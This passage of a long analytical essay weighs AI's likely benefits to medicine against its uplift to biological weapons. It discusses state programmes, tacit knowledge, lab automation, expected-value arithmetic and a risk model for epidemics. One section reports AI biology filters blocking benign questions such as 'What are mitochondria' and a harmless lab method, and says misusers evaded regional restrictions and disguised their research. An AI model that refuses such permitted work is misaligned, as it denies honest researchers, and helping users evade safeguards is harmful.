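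State weapons programmes have all the advantages cited for medicine, including staff, money and laboratories, and they can test in secret. Anyone who expects AI to help drug companies because they have trained teams should expect it to help these programmes for the same reason. According to Sørensen, the Danish assessment finds that AI gives people without professional training a limited advantage but gives competent people a significant one, above all in developing new weapons. All five misuse cases Gounder summarised involved scientists. One may have had ties to a state or military research group, according to Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina.

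Mauroni replies that governments do not need AI for this, because older weapons would serve them well and might be harder to trace. This is a claim about what governments want, and his other work gives some reason to doubt it. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that AI scenarios distract attention from real state programmes, and say the Chinese military is fundamentally rethinking biological warfare. A military doing that may well want new tools. The claim that the risk is small is therefore much better supported for amateurs than for states, where it depends on governments choosing not to use AI.

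### Honest users and better defences

Honest biologists vastly outnumber malicious ones, but whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks also depends on how much harm each malicious user is likely to do. Suppose AI has a million honest users in biology and ten malicious ones, and that over a decade each honest user's work saves one extra life on average, or a million lives in total. If each malicious user has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, a hundredth of the benefit. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss equals the benefit.

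The result therefore depends on the chance of success and the harm per success. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes Claus Wilke, who develops AI for protein design, on both. Wilke accepts that someone might one day kill hundreds or thousands of people with an AI-designed agent, but he doesn't expect an attack that kills millions "for another few decades". Deadlier viruses tend to spread less easily, and he sees no reason to think AI could overcome this without long and expensive basic research. He also doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than COVID did. But COVID killed many millions of people, so his low estimate of the risk rests mainly on success being unlikely.

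AI can also help defenders. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays for selected developers and governments to use its biology model for early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. Sørensen says a Microsoft team used AI to find weaknesses in the software that screens DNA orders, and withheld the finding until the suppliers had fixes. She still thinks defenders are behind. Researchers at the Belfer Center also call outbreak detection "too reactive", because health systems often notice a disease only after it has begun to spread.

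New vaccines and treatments for an engineered disease would need testing, like other medicines. Someone who thinks slow testing will delay cures should therefore expect it to delay these vaccines and treatments too, unless regulators relax the rules in an emergency. Earlier detection depends less on trials, so it is a more promising reason to expect AI to favour defenders.

### An anonymous biologist's case against Anthropic

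In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026, an anonymous biologist attacks both Amodei's medical forecasts and his warnings. The biologist criticizes his hope that AI could replace many slow steps in clinical testing, pointing out that drug companies already know about simulated comparison groups, which are hard to construct and less convincing than groups of real patients assigned at random. A phase 3 trial costs about $100 million, so companies already choose doses carefully, and extra thought would improve the doses only a little.

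These examples rest on a general claim that biology is "bottlenecked by the inherent need to sample, slowly" from the real world. For a given disease, a perfect drug may exist among the 10⁶⁰ possible small drug-like molecules, but the biologist says even superhuman intelligence could not reason its way close to it. This is a good argument against finding the perfect drug by thought alone, but a weaker one against finding better drugs, because nobody searches by sampling at random. A laboratory that tested a million molecules a day for a century would cover fewer than 10¹¹ of them, so researchers have to decide where to look, and better reasoning can help with that.

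The biologist also uses the expectation of slow progress to argue against the risk claims. Anthropic's fear, the biologist says, assumes sudden leaps in AI capabilities, whereas technology advances gradually and gives society time to respond. In support, the post cites essays by its sponsor, Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. The biologist concedes that a model suddenly able to cure a disease might also be able to devise deadly toxins. The biologist therefore disagrees with Amodei mostly about how fast AI will progress, and expects gradual progress for both benefits and harms.

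But slow sampling is less of an obstacle to harm than to medicine, because an attacker who repeats what experts can already do does not have to search 10⁶⁰ possibilities. The biologist does not address this difference.

The post ends by saying that AI could have a tremendous impact on biology and save millions of lives. This is consistent with its scepticism about Amodei's forecasts, because an earlier passage describes AI as a possible accelerant of new therapies "over the course of the next several decades". New treatments that saved 100,000 lives a year for 30 years would save three million people without compressing a century of progress into a decade. Slow sampling limits how quickly the benefits arrive, but they could still become large eventually.

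The biologist measures the benefit over several decades but asks for proof that "current frontier models" make mass murder easier. A like-for-like comparison would also include what AI could do for an attacker over several decades. According to the post's forecast, AI will speed up the validation of therapies as well as their discovery. To do that, AI would have to ease the sampling bottleneck itself, and some of that help might reach people with bad intentions. Gradual progress reduces the risk only if governments and companies use the time to prepare.

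### Who has to prove what

The biologist also argues that, because all technology is dual-use, anyone who wants strong regulation should have to show that this technology has an unusually bad balance of harm to benefit. In the biologist's view, products made for customers have generally been safe, unlike nuclear weapons, which were designed to kill. The biologist adds that examples of successful regulation are misleading, because people remember the rules that lasted and forget failures such as the US government's treatment of cryptography as a munition. Arnold and Mauroni similarly complain that vivid scenarios in weapons policy can draw money away from known threats. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* agrees that the warnings rest on limited evidence.

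This is a sensible demand when regulation is costly and the alleged harm is ordinary. It works less well for rare catastrophes, because a good safety record is weak evidence that they won't happen. If one new technology in 200 were catastrophic, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing 100 in a row without a catastrophe.

The biologist also applies the burden of proof only to risks, insisting on "actual empirical data" before anyone acts on a danger but offering none for the millions of lives AI could save. The biologist writes only that AI "has the potential to" save them, yet refuses to accept a mere possibility as evidence of harm.

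One difficulty with the demand is that outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's biosecurity tests. The biologist instead looked at a biology benchmark the company had released and reports finding several errors within an hour, including a question about a "human organ" that used data from a mouse. These errors are a good reason to want outside checks on the secret tests, but they don't show that the danger is small, since careless tests can underestimate a risk as easily as exaggerate it.

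### Investors, officials and scientists

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an early version of this view in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He counted new medicines among the things AI would improve and rejected most fears about it, but he agreed that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, including biological defence. In 2024, a large group of scientists who design proteins with AI wrote in a statement of principles that the benefits of the technology "far outweigh the potential for harm". They also promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They were judging the tools of that time, and they evidently thought the risk large enough to justify a precaution.

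Some better-known recent statements are less specific. In August 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025). He was talking about runaway superintelligence and job losses, and the administration had warned about AI and pathogens the month before. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, says in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity is "complete nonsense". Nvidia promotes AI for biology, and describes its work with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, on models that could advance drug discovery. But someone can reject the idea that AI will end humanity and still fear a biological attack that kills thousands, so neither remark shows that the speaker thinks biological risk is low.

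Scientists have been more precise about the risk. Many consider existing protections sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. Kaelber thinks dismissive biologists encourage complacency, and he names Wilke and another AI expert, David Bellamy, among them. Wilke's work on AI tools suggests that he expects something from them, but it doesn't show how much he thinks medicine will gain. If he expects large gains within a few years, he would need to explain why the basic research that would take an attacker decades won't delay medicine as much.

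### What safeguards cost honest research

For people who think the risk is small, safeguards against it bring inconvenience and almost no benefit. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. Silicon Canals reported that this happened even to "What are mitochondria". A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the safeguard triggered in sessions where the only input was "Hello". Other users reported sessions that stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

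Even a much more accurate filter would mostly block honest users, because they far outnumber malicious ones. With a million honest users and ten malicious ones, a filter that stopped 99% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones would block about 10,000 honest users and ten malicious ones.

Anthropic responded in August with *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It said it had known that the block would frustrate biologists, but that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", though the announcement did not include the results. A revised filter cut biology-related switches to the older model by about 85%, which mostly helped students, patients and doctors. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology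 research or drug development, because it continued to block subjects such as virology and molecular design. The trained teams on whom hopes for medicine depend therefore still could not use it.

The companies' longer-term answer is to check who their users are. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its normal safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Anthropic is setting up an access programme for its Mythos-class models with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. Such programmes could preserve much of the benefit if approval is quick and widely available. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an academic objects that they favour selected institutions and leave researchers in countries such as Brazil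 with blanket refusals.

Researchers refused by one company's model can often use another. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models about a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four freely downloadable models all answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the best two of those answers at 85% and one from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The test used one harmless question and one grader, so it doesn't show how well those models would help with dangerous work. The anonymous biologist concludes more broadly that, because Chinese models exist, regulation would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year. If that is right, safeguards at American companies hinder honest researchers considerably and protect the public only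 briefly. But it also means that attackers will soon have capable models without those safeguards, so anyone who makes this argument cannot cite the safeguards as a reason to think the risk is small.

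## Limited effects on both: the argument from laboratory work

It matters less who has the best models, or how well companies guard them, if the hard part of biology is work that no model does. Bassil's view that the same difficulties hold back new remedies and new poisons is a short version of an argument that others make at length. It runs roughly like this:

1. To make something work in biology, people need tacit knowledge, suitable equipment, methods adapted to local conditions and many rounds of experiment.
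2. AI mainly supplies written knowledge and reasoning.
3. When a task needs several things at once, more of one helps little while the others remain scarce.

So AI's effect on biology will be limited until the other things become easier to get.

These premises apply to laboratory work whatever its purpose, so anyone who accepts all of them should expect AI to do little for either medicine or weapons, unless they add a premise that separates the two. One such premise is that drug companies already have the skill and equipment and attackers don't, but adding it leads back to the view that the benefits will be large and the risks small.

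The argument depends largely on what "scarce" means, because different people lack different things. A drug company has plenty of skilled staff but still has to wait for cells to grow, while an untrained attacker lacks the skill to grow them. People who make this argument about weapons mostly cite the need for tacit knowledge, and people who make it about medicine mostly cite the slowness of experiments.

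### Instructions without their authors

The fullest argument for limited effects on weapons comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the graduate programme in biodefence at George Mason University. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs), she notes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology to let untrained groups make biological weapons, and she thinks they overrate written instructions.

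Her main example is the Soviet programme. One institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent detailed protocols and samples to factories elsewhere. The factories' staff could not produce the weapons until the designers came to work beside them. Production of the anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years. Even after the designers had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, the factory needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to its equipment and conditions.

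The designers may have been unaware of some of the knowledge they brought with them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people often do things essential to an experiment without noticing, and pass them on by working side by side. Teams also have knowledge that no single member holds, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. She therefore objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as tips that someone could write down.

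In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes what veterans of the Soviet and American bioweapons programmes told her. A new Soviet institute recruited leading civilian virologists, who took about five years to learn weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists to teach them. The Americans, who had no such teachers, said they needed about two decades. She also asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He thought it would be easy, but changed his mind after she asked him to go through the stages one by one.

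These cases are good evidence that documents alone don't transfer skill. They are weaker evidence about AI, which can answer questions as a document cannot. The staff at Stepnogorsk had the instructions but needed the people who understood them, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether it is more like the instructions or the people. Both programmes were also trying to build military arsenals, and a small group might settle for much less.

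In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on AI models up to that year. Most published tests measured whether chatbots helped people find information or plan an attack on paper. A RAND test with 45 participants and an OpenAI test with 100 found no statistically significant gain over the internet alone, though tests of that size can miss a moderate effect. Peppin and colleagues found no study that connected access to information with the later, physical steps. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but that dismissing the possibility of future risk would be irresponsible. Their review is now mainly of historical interest, since AI has improved greatly and researchers have begun running trials in real laboratories.

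### Slow experiments and a small economy

On the medical side, the argument is mostly about time and money. In November 2024, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, replied to Amodei's first essay with *Levers for Biological Progress*. McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks many of today's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists have to test whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium because they cannot predict it. AI could learn to make such predictions, but it would need data from the same slow experiments.

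Cost also limits the number of experiments. According to McCarty, the price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10 in 2024, but it stopped falling around 2020. He would start with cheaper materials and faster versions of common methods. He says researchers could make these improvements without AI, though probably not as quickly. He expects AI to achieve much more once experiments are faster, so his doubts are about the order of events.

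Many COVID vaccines used a method of stabilising the virus's spike protein that scientists had already developed through years of laboratory work on a related virus. Researchers published the protein's structure six weeks after the virus's genetic sequence appeared, and the National Academies say AI could now predict a similar structure in hours. But without the earlier laboratory work, saving six weeks would have made little difference. The Academies also expect AI to propose many new ways of stabilising such proteins. That would shorten the longer part of the job by reducing the number of experiments researchers need, although each experiment would take as long as before.

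Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that even much faster medical research would not be enough to produce radically new treatments, because the world economy is too small to support them. They write for Mechanize, the company that sponsored the anonymous biologist's post. Their main example is the MRI scanner, which nobody could have built in 1925 however much they spent on medical research. It needed liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers, all of which came later from other industries. Similarly, penicillin, discovered in 1928, remained a laboratory curiosity until wartime industry learned to produce it in bulk.

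These examples show that medicine depends on other industries, but not that most patients today are waiting for another industry to advance. Barnett and colleagues are thinking of treatments that would extend human life past 120 years, whereas a better drug for heart disease might need only an existing factory. Although they are sceptical about AI as a medical researcher, they are very optimistic about its eventual effect on medicine, because they expect it to remove the limit by doing all kinds of work throughout the economy.

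### Do people apply the argument to both?

The National Academies explicitly apply the argument to both benefits and risks, writing that the present limits of AI tools for biology, and any improvements in them, "hold true whether for beneficial or harmful applications". They also distinguish between products, since making a single protein is much easier than making something as complex as a virus. An AI-designed antibody is therefore easier to make than an AI-designed virus, but so is a harmful protein. The National Academies are only partly sceptical, because they also expect AI to speed up discovery greatly when researchers combine it with ordinary experiments.

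Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply part of the argument to both benefits and risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform society, because organisations are slow to change, much of their knowledge is unwritten, and societies rightly limit experiments on people, including drug tests. They call the risk of biological weapons real, but no more an AI risk "than it is an internet risk".

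Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains that slow adoption doesn't also protect against misuse, because an attacker has no large organisation to change. For protection they rely instead on the difficulty of getting materials, equipment and practical know-how. This asymmetry is justified, because they say which of their reasons carries over to weapons and which does not. The comparison with the internet is weaker, because it holds only if AI adds little to what people can already find online, which Amodei disputes.

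The blogger eurydicelives writes mainly about weapons in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* (2026) and says of biology that "the thinking is really not the hard part". The table shows what this essay and the other works that focus on either benefits or risks say about the other.

| Work | Main subject | What it says about the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Weapons | Exaggerated fears may lead to rules that limit medical uses; no forecast for medicine |
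| Peppin and colleagues | Weapons | Drug designers have found AI's predicted protein structures hard to use |
| eurydicelives | Weapons | Cures are very hard to make; no estimate of how much AI will help |
| McCarty | Medicine | Nothing |
| Barnett and colleagues | Medicine | Nothing |

A writer can discuss only the benefits or only the risks without being inconsistent. McCarty, for example, limits his essay to laboratory methods and leaves out even clinical trials. But each writer's reasons have implications for the other side, even if the writer doesn't draw them. The slow experiments McCarty describes would also delay an attacker who wanted to make something new. The size of the economy would not stop an attacker who wanted to make the kind of weapon the Soviet Union made, because the Soviet Union did it with the industry of its day.

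Peppin and colleagues treat disappointing results in drug design as evidence that the same tools pose limited danger, so better results should increase their concern. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, by contrast, believes that civilian skill does not transfer easily to weapons, while universities and companies teach medical skills openly. If she is right, AI could do more for medicine than for weapons, although she does not predict this.

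### Can AI coach people through the work?

Critics of the argument, including Amodei, reply that AI can guide people through practical work as well as supply instructions. It can even examine photographs of failed experiments. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge, agrees that the move to physical work is a major obstacle but thinks AI-assisted training might reduce it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, say that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb.

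That case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but it comes from chemistry. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that a trace of contamination that hardly matters in chemistry can multiply in a living culture and ruin it. Olvera also says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to measure small amounts of liquid properly. A reader who has worked with DNA called the essay slightly exaggerated, saying most of this work takes only basic coordination and some college teaching. Practising biologists evidently disagree about how high the barrier is.

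Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes two objections to the idea of AI as a coach. The first is that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, and that experiments have found critical errors in AI-written protocols. The second is that nobody gains laboratory skills from words alone, even if the advice is perfect. The first objection weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes, but people would still need practice.

How much a photograph helps depends on whether the problem is visible. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment. Rodriques tells the story to show why robots cannot yet replace people, since a robot would have to notice an unexpected oily film. But an AI system might notice the film in a photograph and save a professional laboratory months of work.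 It could not detect the faint smell that, according to Olvera, can warn an experienced worker of contamination before anything looks wrong.

High scores on written tests don't show whether coaching works. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, says that a person's ability to do the lab work is what counts.

If coaching works, it will help medicine too. Students and technicians would learn faster, and a small laboratory could try a technique that none of its staff knew. A large drug company would gain less, because its staff can already learn from colleagues. Coaching would therefore increase the risk from novices more than it would speed up drug companies, unless AI also became good at finding faults that puzzle experts, such as the leaking gasket.

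### Robots and contract laboratories

Machines could also replace manual skill. Olvera reports that drug companies and wealthy laboratories already run automated systems, but experts have to adjust them carefully for each new task, so they are of little use to a novice. Even so, the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make this expertise transferable.

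The argument from laboratory work is only that AI's effect is limited until the other inputs change. *Biosecurity and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AI, together with cheaper DNA and automated laboratories, promises revolutionary advances in medicine and could also revolutionise bioterrorism. Someone who expects robots to transform drug research, but also expects the difficulty of manual work to remain a protection against biological weapons, is making incompatible forecasts about robots.

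A difference in timing is easier to defend. Companies that can pay experts to adjust the machines will benefit first, while the risk from novices will rise later, when the machines need less expert attention or when outsiders can rent them. Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, already let small drug firms operate without their own laboratories. Olvera says no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the dangerous steps of making a weapon, but admits that this assumes regulation that does not yet exist. Researchers at the Belfer Center want the US government to license sensitive laboratory equipment and track its sale. Such rules would keep one of the physical barriers in place but create some paperwork for honest laboratories.

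Robots would leave other limits in place. eurydicelives points out that an automated laboratory would still need materials and would still have to repeat failed experiments. It would also have to wait for cells to grow, whatever the purpose of the research. A reader of the essay replied that most of the risk lies in a future where AI designs the research and robots or unskilled workers carry it out with little supervision. In that future, medical research would presumably be highly automated too.

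### People who already have the skill

A lack of practical skill is a barrier only for non-experts. According to Peppin and colleagues, OpenAI found in 2024 that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to make one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that AI may help experts solve problems in their experiments, but says they would still have to check its suggestions in the laboratory.

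She adds that expertise in biology is narrow, and that experience with one organism may be of little use with another. Her best evidence is the virologists who needed five years to learn weapons work. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that Aum Shinrikyo, despite its scientists and money, killed only 13 people even when it released nerve gas in the crowded Tokyo subway. But neither group had an AI to consult, and a good AI adviser may be most helpful to people like a capable virologist moving into an unfamiliar specialism.

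The objection weakens the argument more for medicine, because almost everyone who develops drugs is trained. A lack of tacit knowledge cannot be the main constraint on a company whose staff have it. Anyone who expects AI to do little for medicine has to rely instead on slow experiments, missing industries or the cost of clinical trials. An attacker does not face the cost of trials, but it can discourage investment in medicine even when researchers can model a disease well before testing in humans. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives osteoporosis as an example.

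Even modest help with troubleshooting can matter a great deal to a skilled person who must not fail. eurydicelives says that several steps in ordinary biological work fail more than one time in ten, and that these failures compound. If a project has 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of failure, the chance of completing all of them without a failure is 12%. If AI halved the failure rate at each step, that chance would rise to 36%.

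A drug company can repeat a step that fails. At the higher failure rate, it would need about 22 attempts on average to complete the 20 steps, and at the lower rate about 21, which is only 5% fewer. But the same advice could triple the chances of success for a project with no second supply of materials, whether it is run by an attacker working in secret or by a hospital researcher with a single sample from a patient with a rare disease.

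## The view that serious harm is easier than curing disease

The fourth combination of beliefs is that AI will greatly increase deliberate harm but do much less for medicine, at least for many years. People who hold this view usually argue that the danger will arrive first and that one disaster could outweigh years of medical progress, though almost none of them claim that patients will gain nothing. They point out that an attacker needs no regulator's permission, may have to succeed only once, and can count on some diseases to spread by themselves.

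Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is one of the best-known people giving such warnings, but he is not pessimistic about medicine. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about pandemics, he invented a way to spread an engineered trait through a wild species, which could help prevent malaria. Another podcast interview with him, Center for Humane Technology's *Decoding Our DNA* (2024), covers both why AI has helped biologists so much and the threats it creates. *AI-generated biological viruses?* (Bedford and Lopez, 2026) reports his view that viruses made with AI could help treat infections but that people could also misuse the technology.

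In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, Esvelt (2026) writes that "We desperately need better therapies, faster", but doubts that they would stop an engineered pandemic. His pessimism is therefore about medicine's ability to defend against an attack, not its ability to treat ordinary disease. He doesn't estimate the size or timing of the medical benefits here, so these statements don't show whether he expects the harm to be larger.

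### Harm needs no approval

Developers have to prove that a medicine is safe and effective, but an attacker needs no approval. In the earlier example of a 12-year medicine, AI made four years of the work ten times faster, which made the whole process 1.43 times faster. An attack might take four years of learning and laboratory work, with no trials afterwards. If AI made all of that work ten times faster, the attacker would finish in about five months. AI would speed up the attack far more than the medicine, even though it is no better at harmful biology than at useful biology.

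This example favors the argument because it assumes AI speeds up everything the attacker does. If two of the four years are spent on practice and waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, the attack still takes 2.2 years, which is only 1.8 times faster. The attack is still much quicker than the medicine, but it would have been quicker without AI too. The lack of an approval stage is therefore a good reason to expect harm sooner than cures. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to speed up harm much more than medicine, because that also depends on how much of the attacker's work AI can shorten.

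Developers also learn from trials whether their product works, and an attacker who skips testing gives up that knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo did not have to satisfy a regulator, but its biological attacks all failed. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that past terrorist groups made elementary mistakes and that today's AI could help people avoid some of them. If he is right, good advice could replace some testing, but only for problems the adviser can foresee.

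### One success may be enough

A drug that helped one patient in a hundred would probably fail its trials, but an attack plan that works one time in a hundred is dangerous if enough people try it. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%.

With five attempts, however, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 5%. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how many people would try. Medicine also benefits from single successes, because a company can fail with thousands of molecules and still help millions of people with one that works. AI that makes failed attempts cheaper therefore helps both the company and the attackers. The difference comes after the first success, because the medicine has to keep working in patient after patient, while the attacker may not need to succeed again.

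Amodei answered doubts about motive by saying that even a very rare motive has to appear only once. The number of people who already have relevant skills suggests that such a motive is very rare. According to Transformer, US universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely uncommon. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use such a weapon. She says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which is too few to show whether a lack of knowledge or something else has prevented more.

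A record this short can rule out a high risk but not a low one. If the chance of an epidemic from an attack had been 10% a year, the chance of going 25 years without one would have been only 7%. At 1% a year, it would have been 78%. So people who find the record reassuring and people who think 1% a year is alarming may both be reading it correctly.

Moulange agrees that few people want to cause mass harm, but says that some do. He and Esvelt both cite the Soviet Union, where, Esvelt writes, a 1971 smallpox outbreak was later linked to a weapons test. Esvelt adds that the country signed the treaty banning biological weapons the next year but kept its programme. According to Moulange, Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, told a US Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use such weapons strategically. Outsiders cannot check those records. The Soviet case shows that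 a government may want these weapons, but it does not show how many individuals do. The Soviet Union also built its weapons without AI.

Some recent evidence also shows what people ask AI to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five cases involving scientists that Gounder summarised. The users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company also found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

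Anthropic could not tell whether any of them meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody. The cases show that some people seek AI's help with research that could contribute to a weapon, and that some of them hide what they are doing, but not how many people want to carry out an attack.

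### Spreading disease and organised defence

Amodei thinks biology favours attackers because disease agents "spread rapidly on their own", while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Much of the damage happens before they can respond. He is more hopeful about computer security, because defenders there may at least be able to keep up.

Speed matters because epidemics can grow quickly. If cases double every five days, they increase 64-fold in 30 days. The epidemic is therefore far larger if a vaccine arrives a month late, but detecting the disease a month earlier brings an equally large advantage. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a RAND study, reports that biology gives attackers a distinct advantage overall, although defenders have more money, better infrastructure and open science. It predicts that cheaper biotechnology and AI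 will erode the defenders' lead in resources, and suggests faster regulatory review of vaccines and treatments as one way to respond.

Amodei also accepts that technology might shift the balance towards defence. His suggestions include monitoring for outbreaks, cleaning indoor air and improving protective equipment. None of these needs clinical trials, so someone who expects AI to help attackers quickly should consider whether it could help with these defences just as quickly. The main obstacle is that somebody has to pay for and install them before an attack.

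Esvelt goes further than Amodei, saying that defences which usually work against natural evolution "will fail miserably against a competent attacker", who can study them and design around them. Kaelber expects more from ordinary defences. He thinks AI tools can alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch, so the best protection is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses.

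Much of this disagreement is about which attacker to expect. Copying a known virus takes the least skill, but doctors may already have a vaccine or treatment for it. Designing around those defences takes more skill and requires slow experiments, as designing a medicine does. A pessimist can't assume that an attack will be as easy as copying and as hard to stop as a successful new design, unless they also expect AI to make design reliable without much testing. In that case, they should expect AI to make designing medicines more reliable too.

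### Why people with some training may matter more

Companies often test whether AI could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Moulange suspects they chose novices partly because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit. In 2024, he and his colleagues argued that moderately capable people would gain more from AI, because complete novices would fail even with help and the most capable groups could already do terrible things without it. He compares this with AI coding tools, which help software engineers more than people who have never programmed.

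His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, describes this as an S-shaped curve, with expertise along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. The curve is steepest in the middle, so that is where help makes the most difference. For example, imagine that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by seven:

| | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
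| Partly trained person | 20% | 64% | 44 |
| Leading expert | 95% | 99% | 4 |

The partly trained person's chance of success has risen by far the most in percentage points, although the novice's has risen the most as a multiple. The number of added successes also depends on how many people try. If 1,000 novices tried for every ten partly trained people, the novices would add about six successes and the partly trained people about four. Moulange's conclusion therefore depends on novices not greatly outnumbering partly trained people among those who would really try.

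Who AI helps also depends on how difficult the task is. Moulange and Wiblin agree that AI might help only a state programme or a top academic laboratory to make something nobody has made before, because everyone else would be too far from success.

All this is a good reason not to be reassured when novices fail, but it doesn't show that causing harm is easier than curing disease, because AI would also help partly trained people in medical research. Moulange says some PhD students describe AI as transformational for their work, though he knows of no regular survey that measures how much it helps legitimate biology.

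### How a small rise in ability can produce a large expected loss

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) estimates what a given test result would mean for the risk to society. He considers only individuals or very small groups who use a virus to start an epidemic, which leaves out state programmes and diseases such as anthrax. His model calculates expected deaths per year by multiplying the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths in such an epidemic.

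In his main scenario, future AI coaches people in laboratory work and helps them plan an attack, and nobody adds further safeguards. The inputs that change are the shares who could make a virus and who would try:

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
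| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Together, these changes raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would rise from 1.5% to nearly 10%.

A gain of ten percentage points raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. That is an elevenfold increase, or two million more people. Righetti also assumes that graduates become twice as likely to try, so the risk from them rises about 22-fold. Total risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the starting risk comes from the PhDs, whose ability only doubles.

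The claim that attempts would double concerns motive and behaviour, not ability. A rough calculation from the rounded inputs suggests that the yearly chance would reach about 0.6% without the doubling, instead of 1.0%. A laboratory trial could test whether AI makes ten more graduates in every hundred capable of an attack, but not whether twice as many of them would attempt one.

Amodei also suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated, whereas Righetti's model assumes that a capable PhD is ten times as likely to try to make a virus as a capable science graduate is without AI. Both could be right if people without training are more likely to want to kill, but biologists are more likely to think of using a virus. But if the negative correlation also holds for viruses, the model understates how much risk AI would add by making less trained people capable.

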